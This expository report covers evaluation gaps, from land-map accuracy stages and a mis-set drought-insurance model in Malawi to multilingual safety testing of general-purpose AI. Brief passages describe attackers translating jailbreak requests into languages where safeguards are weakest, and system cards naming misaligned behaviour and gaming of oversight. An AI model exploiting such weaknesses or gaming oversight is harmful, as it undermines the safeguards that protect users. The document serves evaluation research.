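The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, uses four stages to grade how thoroughly a satellite product has been tested. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) explains what these stages mean for land maps.

| Stage | What the testers have done |
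|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the map with reference data at a few places, which they need not have chosen at random |
| 2 | Drawn a probability sample from the whole map, covered the whole period it describes, and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal, but with some flaw or gap in the method or its description |
| 3 | Done the same while following good practice throughout, with margins of error for the whole map and each class |
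| 4 | Repeated the stage 3 test for each new version or year |

A new map does not have to pass through the stages in order. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend that producers aim for stage 3 from the start and move to stage 4 if they update the map. CEOS keeps a public list of land maps and includes only those that have reached at least stage 2, so a buyer can learn something about a map's testing without reading the technical papers.

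The stage describes how well a map was tested, so a map with poor accuracy can reach stage 3 if its makers measure and publish that accuracy properly. WorldCover's validation report, for example, gave a recall of only 50.8% for African cropland. A high stage also does not guarantee a thorough test in any one country, because a global sample may include few points there. Tyukavina and colleagues advise caution in using a map nationally or locally if its makers have validated it only globally.

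Few land maps have reached stage 4, mainly because money for repeated checks is scarce. Tyukavina and colleagues want producers to reserve at least 30% of a mapping budget for validation and to plan it before they start mapping. They warn that AI now lets people produce maps faster than anyone tests them, and regard a map without an accuracy assessment as an untested hypothesis.

### Cost, timing and bad districts

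A random sample with good labels measures performance in use, including any loss from concept shift, without assuming that the new place resembles the training data. The main obstacle is the number of points. Olofsson and colleagues give a formula for a simple random sample:

n = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

If a map's accuracy is about 85%, auditors need 196 sample points to estimate it within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. To do the same for each of 50 districts, they need 9,800, nearly three times as many as Kerner and colleagues had for eight countries.

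An audit that uses only a national sample can miss a district where the map is badly wrong. Suppose a map is wrong everywhere in a district that covers 2% of a country. National accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, and only about four of 196 sample points will fall in that district. Sampling by district solves this, but only for districts that the auditors thought to separate.

Fieldwork raises the cost further. Teams can save on travel by checking many neighbouring points at once, but these points resemble each other, so the extra ones add little information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study of land-cover area in which a whole block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 scattered random points. Labelling from images is cheaper and may be good enough to separate fields from forest, but it is less reliable for crops that look alike.

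Audits also tend to come late. The 11 African maps describe years from 2009 to 2020, and the comparison appeared in 2023. By then, food-security monitoring systems were already using such maps. The crop mask of ASAP, a system that warns of poor harvests, was one of the 11 and had an average F1 of 0.52. This delay is avoidable, because a producer can pay for an independent sample before release.

### Fit for one use and not another

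Map-makers can reply that a map that scores low on one task can still be useful for another. A map with 500-metre pixels may suit a climate model even though it misses most small farms, and few users need every class to be equally accurate. Kerner and colleagues largely agree. They found no map that was best in every country and on every measure, and they recommend choosing a map to suit the purpose.

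In Zambia, for example, Digital Earth Africa's map correctly marked 96% of the cropland, but 60% of the land it marked as cropland was something else. Esri's map correctly marked 73% of the cropland, and only 22% of the land it marked as cropland was something else. An agency looking for every farm that a flood might have reached would prefer Digital Earth Africa's map, while one measuring the average greenness of crops would prefer Esri's because less forest and pasture would be mixed in.

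The reply is weaker when nobody has tested the use in question. Kerner and colleagues calculated the average greenness of the land classified as cropland on each map, a figure that monitoring systems use to assess the season. In Kenya, all 11 maps agreed on 61% of the land, more than in any other country except Mali. Yet the greenness curves differed more in Kenya than anywhere else in the study, because nearly all of the agreement was on non-cropland. Kerner and colleagues advise users to collect their own test data for their task if no suitable data exist.

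## Failures found after people relied on the model

Errors in a model are easier to trace in insurance than in maps, because a wrong figure changes a payment. In 2015 Malawi's government paid $4.7 million for drought insurance whose payout depended on a computer model. A severe drought followed, but the model's final estimate was that 20,594 people were affected, far too few for a payout. In May 2016 the government, with help from UN agencies and charities, estimated that about 6.5 million people needed food aid.

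The model, Africa RiskView, calculates a crop's water shortage from rainfall, using settings that people choose for each country. It does not use machine learning, but the failure resembles those of crop classifiers because specialists had fitted the settings to past droughts and the government then relied on them in a season when many farmers grew a different type of maize.

### How the policy turned rainfall into money

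Malawi bought the policy from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The payout depended on a calculated figure rather than measured losses, so that money could arrive before a full survey of the damage. ARC and a working group of Malawian specialists chose the model's settings together, a process they call customisation.

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, describes most of the calculation:

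1. Estimate the rainfall in each ten-day period from satellite data.
2. Assume that farmers plant once 20 mm of rain falls in one such period.
3. Compare the water available in each period with what the maize needs at that stage. Count 95% of the rain as absorbed, and carry up to 50 mm of any surplus into the next period.
4. Combine the results into an index of how fully the season met the crop's needs, and compare it with the median of the past five seasons.
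5. Where the index is low, estimate how many people are affected from fixed data on poverty and other vulnerabilities.
6. Multiply that number by a response cost per person.

The cost per person was $42, according to Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView*, a World Bank review. Reeves calculates from ARC's data that Malawi would receive about 27% of the modelled cost above $58.58 million, up to a maximum of $30 million:

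payout = 0.27 × (people affected × $42 − $58.58 million)

The table shows this formula's results for the different 2015/16 counts. The corrected count is the one implied by the payout Malawi eventually received.

| Count | People affected | Modelled cost | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, mid-season | 4 million | $168 million | $29.5 million |
| Model, end of season | 20,594 | $0.9 million | None |
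| Model, after correction | 2.1 million | $88.6 million | $8.1 million |
| National assessment | 6.5 million | $273 million | $30 million (the maximum) |

The last row is only for comparison, because the policy did not use the national assessment. The assessment also counted everyone who would lack food for any reason, while the model was meant to isolate the effect of that season's drought. Malawi had suffered floods and drought the year before, so some of the 6.5 million would have needed help even without that season's drought.

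### Officials refuse to sign

e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of ARC*, which consultants wrote for the British government, traces how the error came to light. The rains started late, and several dry spells and unusual heat followed. Midway through the season, the model's count reached 4 million. Several weeks of heavy rain then reduced it to about 20,000.

In April 2016, ARC's coordinator in the Malawian government and other members of the working group refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they had seen. The model was wrong about where people were affected as well as how many. According to Reeves, it placed them all in two central districts, while field studies found that the south was worst hit.

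ARC and the Malawian specialists visited three districts in April and May and confirmed the mismatch. ARC then hired a consultant from a Malawian agricultural research centre, who studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September. ARC announced a payout of $8.1 million on 14 November, and Malawi received it in January 2017, nine months after declaring an emergency. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August.

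The officials noticed the problem within weeks of the harvest, so most of the delay came afterwards. ARC's technical team compared the model's results with government field assessments during the season and did a fuller check when it ended, but not before ARC decided on a payout. ARC also had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision.

The error did not cause the food crisis, and even with a correct count, the policy would have paid for only a small part of the response. The government put the total cost at $395 million. The maximum payout would have covered less than 8% of that, and the actual payout covered about 2%. But the policy's main attraction was a fast payout, and the error prevented one.

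### The wrong maize

ARC and the working group had set the model for maize that matures in 120 to 140 days. The surveys found that many farmers had switched to varieties that take about 90 days. Reeves puts these faster varieties at 60% of the maize planted.

Suppose, for simplicity, that maize needs the same amount of water in every ten-day period, and a three-week dry spell leaves two periods without any. A 90-day crop has nine periods and gets enough water in seven, so its index is 78%. A 130-day crop has thirteen periods and gets enough in eleven, so its index is 85%. If the normal value is 80%, the model classifies the first crop as in drought but not the second, although the rainfall is identical.

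Late rain adds to the difference, because a slow-growing crop still has weeks to use it, while a fast-growing one may already have failed. According to ARC, a three-week dry spell hit the 90-day maize while it was flowering, when lack of water does great damage.

African Risk Capacity (2016) said when it announced the payout that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's ground measurements. If so, a check of the rainfall data alone would have found nothing wrong. The relation between rain and harvest had changed because the crop had changed, which is a form of concept shift. A comparison with earlier seasons, like the one used to define the area of applicability, might have flagged the unusual pattern of downpours and dry spells, but it could not have shown which maize farmers were growing.

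Some Malawian specialists dispute that the rainfall data were sound. In the case studies for e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), members of the team working on the water index recall a correlation of only 60% between satellite and weather-station rainfall. They say they would have advised more testing before Malawi signed but were not given the chance. Other interviewees accuse them of avoiding blame. The government also had to set aside money for the premium well before the year's customisation was complete, which left little room for a negative result.

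Testing the model on past droughts could also have missed the maize problem if farmers grew slower-maturing varieties in those years. ARC's interim analysis suggested that the team may have made the mistake because it focused on matching past droughts instead of current farming. ARC maintains that data on the switch to faster-maturing maize were not available when the team chose the model's settings. However, part of the government knew that these varieties were spreading. It expected a dry El Niño year, advised farmers to plant them, and gave free seed to about 1.8 million people.

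### A sound engine or a defective model

ARC concluded that the modelling software was robust and that one national input had been wrong. Its best evidence is that correcting the maize setting raised the count from 20,594 to about 2 million, which ARC described as a reasonable representation of conditions on the ground.

Reeves argues that the model and the process around it were both defective. The calculation used typical temperatures, although heat dries out crops faster. It gave no extra weight to water shortages at the stages when maize is most vulnerable, and it ignored rising food prices, which also hurt people who buy their maize. The five-year comparison period contained mostly dry years, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry in 2015/16. More districts would have counted with a ten-year period. Few people outside ARC could examine any of this, and Reeves could still find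 no detailed public analysis of the Malawi result six months after the payout was announced.

Both sides had an interest in their explanation. ARC needed governments and reinsurers to keep trusting its model, while ActionAid opposed this kind of insurance and wanted donors to fund other forms of support. e-Pact found the maize explanation convincing as a major cause but could not confirm that it was the only one.

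The consultant's report, which ARC did not publish, found low yields in both fast- and slow-growing maize. This conflicts with an ARC spokesperson's claim, reported in Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*, that the slower maize survived. In the consultant's survey, 53% of farmers said heat had made the dry spells worse. Reeves also reports that an earlier ARC analysis had switched the model to faster maize and still found too few people affected for a payout.

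The corrected count is weak evidence that the rest of the model was right. ARC chose the new setting after it knew about the drought, so the improved match doesn't show how well the model would work in a new season. Reeves quotes an internal ARC presentation that was more cautious than the public announcement. It called the model "imperfect by nature" and suggested that errors that usually cancel out had all gone in the same direction in Malawi.

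e-Pact concluded that ARC and the government shared responsibility, and that agronomists and weather specialists had too little say in the customisation. The disagreement matters mainly for the remedy. If the maize setting was the only fault, a regular survey of what farmers plant would be enough. If heat also mattered, the calculation itself needed to change. ARC's technical team did begin looking at ways to include temperature and the timing of dry spells, which suggests that it saw a problem beyond the maize.

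### Which settings mattered most

ARC asked the World Bank to review the model, and Bavandi led the work between November 2016 and January 2017. The review lasted five days and covered maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and rangeland in Mauritania. Bavandi changed one setting at a time and recalculated the response cost for each past season, then tried combinations of changes.

For Malawi's costly years, the length of the maize season was the most influential setting, followed by the rule for when planting starts and the amount of water the soil can hold. The most influential settings differed in the other two countries, so a checklist based on Malawi would have missed some of them.

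When Bavandi combined several changes, two-thirds of the estimates for Malawi's costly years stayed within $50 million of the original. The average modelled cost in those years was $78 million, for which the 2015/16 policy would pay about $5 million. It would pay nothing if the cost were $50 million lower and about $19 million if it were $50 million higher. These figures are rough because the review tested only some combinations, many of which Bavandi classed as unlikely.

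A shorter maize season does not always raise the estimated cost. In one combination that included 90-day maize, the estimate for 2010 fell by $60 million. ARC therefore had to find out what farmers were growing, because adding a standard margin to every result would not have fixed the problem.

The review measured only how much the results varied, so it could not show which maize setting was right. But it needed no harvest data or field visits. If ARC had run the same analysis before selling the policy, it would have known to check the maize season assumption first. The household survey that later found the error could then have taken place before the drought.

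### What ARC changed

The correction was costly for ARC as well. Its reinsurers, the companies that take on part of its risk, had agreed to cover results from the original settings, so ARC had to pay Malawi without their help, according to *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020). The UN's World Food Programme funded this cost-benefit study on ARC's behalf.

DFID, then Britain's aid department, paid for a further review of the model and promised stronger quality checks on each country's settings. Mauritania's customisation now included both fast- and slow-growing varieties of sorghum. By 2020 ARC also had written principles for cases where the model and the actual losses disagree. Kramer and colleagues recommended that each country set out in its plan, in advance, what will happen in such a case. They also suggested using farmers' phone photographs to update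 planting dates and growth stages during the season.

*Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Hillier, Ward and colleagues, 2022) found that ARC had a clear process for reviewing the quality of customisations, but that improvements to the model itself had been limited to new features and refinements. Several member states were increasingly dissatisfied with the crop model, and the evaluators recommended a fundamental external review of it.

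Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17. Officials gave the late payout as their main reason, though they also expected good rains. The country later bought cover again and received $11.2 million after the 2024 drought (AP, *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*, 2024) and about $3.4 million in July 2025. These payments show that the insurance can pay out in a drought, but they do not show whether the model's counts were accurate.

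### A disputed case in Kenya

Kenya also left the scheme for 2016/17, after a drought for which it received no payout. Several members of its working group told e-Pact that the customisation had been flawed for the first two years, and some said the model had not predicted the drought's impact accurately. Other officials thought politicians had misunderstood a policy meant only for severe droughts. The price of the premium and an approaching election also influenced the decision.

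The missing payout does not prove the model failed, because a drought visible on the ground can still fall below the agreed threshold. Showing an error would require an independent estimate of how many people the drought had affected. Specialists in Kenya who knew the latest settings had more confidence in them than those less familiar with the changes, who remained sceptical.

Kenya at least avoided the problem of a national average masking regional drought, because it insured its arid and semi-arid lands separately. Reeves describes an earlier Malawian scheme that used a single national average and never paid out in four years, despite droughts. Each time one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold. Malawian officials said this experience made them want separate regional cover from ARC, but the 2015/16 policy treated the country as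 a whole. ARC says the two sides raised the idea but did not discuss it thoroughly.

### Why case reports cannot give a failure rate

The investigations in Malawi identified a wrong setting, the people who noticed its effects, and the cost of the delay. An accuracy score would have revealed none of this. But a collection of such cases cannot show how often models fail, because a failure becomes a public case only if someone notices it and then reports it:

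public cases = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose one model fails 10 times, and users notice 8 of the failures and publicly report 4. Another model fails 100 times, but users notice only 10 and publicly report 2. The second model has half as many public cases, although it failed ten times as often.

The model's failure in Malawi was unusually likely to become public. The government had not received money it expected, during a national emergency that charities and journalists were already covering. An error in the government's favour would have attracted less attention, because a government that receives a generous payout has little reason to investigate. ARC calculated that similar insurance would have paid Malawi $15.6 million for the previous season, when 2.8 million people needed food aid. That is nearly twice the payout for 2015/16, when more than twice as many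 people needed help. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the model covers only drought.

Failures that a team corrects before outsiders hear of them are missing too. If ARC's specialists find and change a wrong crop setting during customisation, there may be no public report. A list of known failures therefore leaves out many cases where checking worked, as well as those where nobody checked.

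ARC had sold more than 25 policies to eight countries by the 2017 evaluation. One acknowledged failure among 25 policies would be a 4% failure rate only if someone had examined the other seasons as closely as Malawi's.

Comparing modelled costs with actual costs in every year on record gives a better estimate of how often the model goes wrong. Kramer and colleagues did this by country. The two were fairly well correlated in Burkina Faso, Senegal, Zimbabwe and Kenya's rangelands. In many other places the correlation was low or very uncertain, partly because the records were so short (Ghana had only one year of data).

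## What evaluations of general-purpose AI cover

Africa RiskView had one task, estimating how many people a drought had affected, and the specialists who set it up for Malawi still overlooked the maize that many farmers were growing. General-purpose AI has far more tasks and users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, put the number of people using the leading systems every week at 700 million or more. No developer can test every combination of place, language, task and user, so each has to choose which ones to test.

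### Impressive in tests, weaker in use

The International AI Safety Report is a review of research written for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", where AI systems often do well in tests before release but less well in real conditions. They attribute the gap to outdated tests, test questions that appeared in the training data, and a narrow choice of tasks.

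The narrow choice of tasks is a coverage gap. Test questions that leak into training data are a separate problem, which can be fixed by writing new questions. Most developers neither track nor disclose these leaks, according to the review, so outsiders often cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

The review also cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that took people considerable effort to make usable in a real project, because its documentation, formatting and quality were not good enough. A test that only runs the code would have used the wrong metric and counted it as a success. In another study, accuracy on maths problems fell significantly when researchers added irrelevant information. This is closer to a coverage gap, because real questions often include unnecessary details that exam questions usually leave out.

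Users are part of the deployment setting too, but a test in which the model answers alone can't measure how well they work with it. In one study, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Another study found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help.

### Languages and cultures

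Bengio and colleagues report that models perform best in English, which they link to training data mostly from Western sources. In an evaluation across 83 languages, models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with few digital texts. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Models also recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately. A test with mostly American questions would hide much of this weakness, as the plains fields hid the hill farms in the crop example.

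The 79% and 12% figures come from different questions, so part of the gap could arise because the Ethiopian questions were harder for a machine to answer or to grade. This matters for explaining the gap but matters little to users in Ethiopia, who would presumably find questions about their own daily life easy.

The benchmarks also lean heavily towards English. When little text exists in a language, developers have little to train or test on, so the model is likely to be weak in the same languages where nobody has measured its performance.

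Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by major AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In July 2026, the forum reported that AILuminate, a widely known safety benchmark, covered 12 kinds of harm in Chinese, English and French, and that its makers planned to add five Asian languages.

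Twenty languages out of 7,000 is less than 0.3%, but that percentage exaggerates the gap for ordinary use, because a few languages have hundreds of millions of speakers and thousands have very few. If the tested languages account for 85% of a product's conversations, its overall accuracy is uncertain by 15 percentage points, because accuracy in the untested languages could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, as in the untested fourth setting in the crop example.

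Deliberate misuse is different because attackers choose the setting. Someone who wants a model to explain how to make a weapon can translate the request into whichever language its safeguards work least well in. The risk then depends on the highest failure rate in any language the attacker can use, rather than on the average weighted by ordinary use, so a language with few speakers can matter as much as English.

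### How much developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers and outsiders report about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Of these, unequal performance is the most closely related to coverage gaps.

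The team searched from July to October 2025. It took candidate models from existing indexes and leaderboards, then collected the technical reports, model cards, blog posts and press releases that developers published with 186 model releases. It also found 248 later sources, most produced entirely by outsiders, through structured searches for peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards.

Annotators scored each subject in a report from 0 to 3: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items to check how well they agreed.

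Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for level of detail, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. In a statistical model, the odds of reaching a given level of detail were about 9 to 106 times lower for developers' reports than for outsiders', depending on the subject. The estimate is least reliable for working conditions, which hardly any outsiders had published on and only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned.

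The two averages are not quite comparable. The team searched for outside papers by subject, so it found papers that addressed that subject, but it scored each developer's report on all seven subjects and gave 0 for each one missing. An outside paper that covered one subject perfectly and ignored the other six would average 0.43 if scored the same way, so the outside average of 2.64 must leave out most of the subjects that outsiders did not address. The result shows that outsiders usually explain their tests well, not that they test every model on every subject. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders concentrate on popular models, mainly from the United States and then from China.

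The next table gives average scores for some of the developers, across all their sampled releases.

| Developer | Unequal performance | Sensitive content | Bias | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.74 |
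| Anthropic | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Most of these companies scored below 2 on unequal performance, so their average report did not give a concrete result. Mistral ranks last overall but second in the table on unequal performance, so a company's total score is a poor guide to what it reports about any one subject.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. The evidence is stronger for environmental costs, where the average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average score for bias was only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. Each quarter includes between 1 and 22 models, with only four in the third quarter of 2022, so a few detailed reports can change an average considerably.

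The team also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said enterprise customers focus heavily on toxic content because it can harm their reputation. This may help explain why sensitive content had the most consistent reporting of the seven subjects. Other failures, such as giving farmers worse answers in Amharic, are less likely to embarrass a company in public.

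The study measured what developers disclosed, so a low score can mean that a developer ran a test and kept the result private. It excluded joint reports with specialist evaluators such as METR, because these mainly cover dangers outside the seven subjects, such as biological weapons. It also covered models before anyone had adapted them to a particular use, so it cannot show how well a hospital or a farm ministry tested its own product.

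### What the developers' documents name

Developers usually publish a system card or model card that describes a new model's tests and known limits. The 2026 cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover dangerous abilities and demanding office work in some detail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a virology test and Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In its card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic names several tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment generalisation, meaning whether a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. Both companies have since released newer versions.

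Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups its frontier safety tests by type of danger and includes outside testing for several types. The product announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presents the model as suited to coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) also emphasises software engineering and knowledge work.

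Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from February 2026 includes an automated check of safety policies "across multiple languages". Google DeepMind (2026) warns that language detection in its speech translator, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, can perform poorly with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages.

| Model | Tasks or trades named | Dangers named | Languages or users named |
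|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Virology, running a small business | Biological misuse | Not compared here |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Software security | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Not compared here |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Not compared here | Misaligned behaviour, gaming of oversight | Not compared here |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September and October 2026) | Coding, enterprise knowledge work, cyber defence | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Not compared here |
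| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Not compared here | Unsafe content | "Multiple languages" |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (August 2026) | Speech translation | Not compared here | Speakers with non-native accents |

"Not compared here" means only that the table has no entry for that cell. The company may have run such a test, and developers may also test settings they never mention in public.

Even where there is an entry, the label is broad. "Enterprise knowledge work" could describe the work of a tax accountant in Nairobi or a contract lawyer in Ohio, who work under different laws and may write in different languages. A good average score on such work doesn't show how well the model does for either of them, just as one score for "hill smallholdings" could cover two kinds of farm. The mention of a trade in an announcement is also a statement about the intended market, which is weaker evidence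 than a test result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's multilingual result differed from the previous version's by less than 0.2 percentage points. An average can stay almost the same even when the score in one language changes a lot. If a test gave 20 languages equal weight, and one language fell by 10 points while each of the others rose by about 0.6, the average would rise by 0.1 points. Google also notes that its results come from automated evaluations rather than human reviewers, and automated graders have been unreliable in some languages.

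Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its alignment tests its staff had built after training. Such tests are less likely to share the quirks of the training data, but OpenAI still chooses what they cover.

### Joint tests in ten languages

Governments have begun to test models in settings that developers test little. Eleven jurisdictions now have an AI safety institute or a similar body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI website. Some of these bodies run tests together. Korea and Singapore, for example, tested whether AI agents leak data.

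In 2025, Singapore's institute led the largest multilingual exercise described by the Frontier Model Forum, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards against five categories of harm. Some prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

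Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The exercise also exposed a fault in using a second language model to grade answers, which developers often do because human graders are slow and expensive. In several languages, the automated grades differed materially from those of human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

An unreliable grader can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 15% in Telugu. The grader catches 95% of harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both. The measured rates are:

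English: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 2% = 11.3%

Telugu: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 2% = 10.7%

The model would look slightly safer in Telugu, even though it gives harmful answers 50% more often in that language. Testing more prompts would make the figures more precise without correcting the error. Crop researchers have the same problem when they score a new model against a map that another classifier produced.

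In a separate exercise, a Singapore government agency brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in AI output in regional languages, and they found more than 1,000. This shows that local people can find faults that a translated test might miss. But a failure rate can't be calculated from the results, because the participants were trying to provoke stereotypes and the total doesn't include their unsuccessful attempts.

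Safeguards have shown weaker results outside English, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether the cause is the model itself or the separate filters that a company places around it. The remedy depends on the cause, as it did for the missing wheat in North Dakota.

### A bank assistant in three languages

The joint exercise tested models with prepared prompts. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested an assistant already deployed in the lobby of an international financial institution. Meng, who works for a technology company in Shenzhen, wrote 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The three versions of each question had the same intent and involved the same risk, such as a promise the bank's staff had not authorised.

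The 81 answers averaged 23.15 points out of 24. Meng compared the highest and lowest scores across the three languages for each question and found a difference in 14 of the 27 questions, of at least 3 points in five of them and 9 points in one. An answer that loses 9 points lowers the average by only 0.11, so it barely changed the overall score. The automated grader also labelled some of the low-scoring answers "excellent".

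Language may not explain all of these differences. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the 81 answers include only one for each of the 27 questions in each of the three languages. Each difference is the highest score minus the lowest, which can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce some positive differences. Asking each question several times in each language would show how much scores vary when the language stays the same.

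Meng presents the pilot as early evidence and treats a difference in scores as a reason for human review, not as proof of a failure. The pilot was a small test of one system by someone with a commercial interest in such systems. But it tested the product customers used, including its instructions and settings, and compared languages question by question. Mandarin, Cantonese and English all have many speakers, so the test provides little evidence about languages with few digital texts.

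### Why farm advice combines several gaps

Suppose an agency wants to offer rice growers in Telangana a chatbot in Telugu. The joint exercise provides some evidence about safeguards in that language. IndQA, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in late 2025 and built with help from domain experts, tests cultural understanding and reasoning in 12 languages and 10 areas of knowledge. Neither was designed to measure whether a chatbot recommends the right pesticide dose for a pest in a Telangana rice field.

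The agency could not safely infer a model's accuracy on farming questions in Telugu from separate tests of language and subject. A model might correctly answer 90% of general questions in English, 85% of them in Telugu, and 80% of farming questions in English. If the two losses added up, it would correctly answer 75% of farming questions in Telugu. The true figure could be much lower if farmers use local names for pests that the model recognizes only by their English names. To measure it, the agency would need to test the model on farming questions in Telugu, preferably ones that farmers have asked.

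Testing every combination this way is infeasible. Twenty languages, 50 countries and 30 trades make 30,000 combinations, though many would never occur. At 196 questions each, as in the map-audit example, the full set would need almost 5.9 million questions with reliable answers.

Farm advice is also prone to concept shift, because the right answer to the same question changes with location. "When should I plant maize?" has one answer in Iowa and another in Malawi, where it may also depend on whether the seed matures in 90 days or 130. If a tester translates an American question and keeps the American answer, the test will score bad advice as correct. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translating English tests can distort their meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent.

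Farmers may find it hard to notice a mistake in such advice. Many models write fluently in many languages, and Bengio and colleagues report that people may trust wrong answers that sound fluent and confident. When a crop map labels a rice paddy "other", by contrast, its user can see a reason to doubt it.

### How quickly the findings age

General-purpose models may avoid some of the failures found in crop models. The released Prithvi model had no label for rice, whereas a language model has no fixed list of answers, and its training data may include text about rice in many languages. Broad training makes a new question more likely to resemble something in the training data. The larger version of Prithvi also narrowed, but did not close, the gap between American and European sites.

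Some limits on what AI can do have changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. At the time, the best systems could complete half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

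The same February list of limits included weaker performance in languages with little digital presence than in English. Progress on software is weak evidence about that limit, because many languages have neither the plentiful training data nor the automatic checks that code has. One study in the review found that models reason more effectively in languages with many digital texts, which could widen the gap as developers rely more on reasoning.

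The figures of 79% for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia therefore describe models from before February 2026. They may overstate the difference in current models, or retesting may show that much of it remains. Outside testers struggle to keep up. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards in the Gemini family published or updated between 19 February and 5 November 2026, an average of one every two and a half weeks.

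There is more recent evidence of one gap, safety in languages other than English. In July 2026, a year after the joint exercise, the Frontier Model Forum still described emerging evidence that safety performance can degrade in those languages, citing research published that May. At a summit in India that February, AI companies had pledged to improve their evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures.

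## Using the agricultural practices to test general-purpose AI

Most of the practices that exposed gaps in crop models have a counterpart for general-purpose AI, and researchers have tried several of these on a small scale. They are easiest to apply to a narrow deployment, such as one in a chain of clinics, and hardest for a chatbot that anyone can use for any purpose.

### Holding out a language

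In a leave-one-region-out test, researchers retrain a crop model without data from one region, then test it on that region. Few organisations could afford to retrain a large language model without, say, Estonian. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper version, leaving each language out of a forecast of the models' accuracy rather than out of their training.

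The team prepared 100 templates for school maths problems in each of 15 languages. It changed the names and numbers to produce 20 versions of each template, or 30,000 problems in all. It then fitted a formula to predict whether a model would solve a problem. The main inputs were the model's size, whether it reasoned at length before answering, how much web text exists in the language, and how far the language's grammar differs from English. The team left out one language, refitted the formula on the rest, forecast each model's accuracy in the omitted language, and repeated this for all 15.

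The forecasts were wrong by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for a simple baseline built from averages. Adding results from just 10 templates in the missing language reduced the error to about 4 points. Some forecasts were far off. The formula predicted that Apertus-70B would solve 75% of the English problems, but the model solved 23%.

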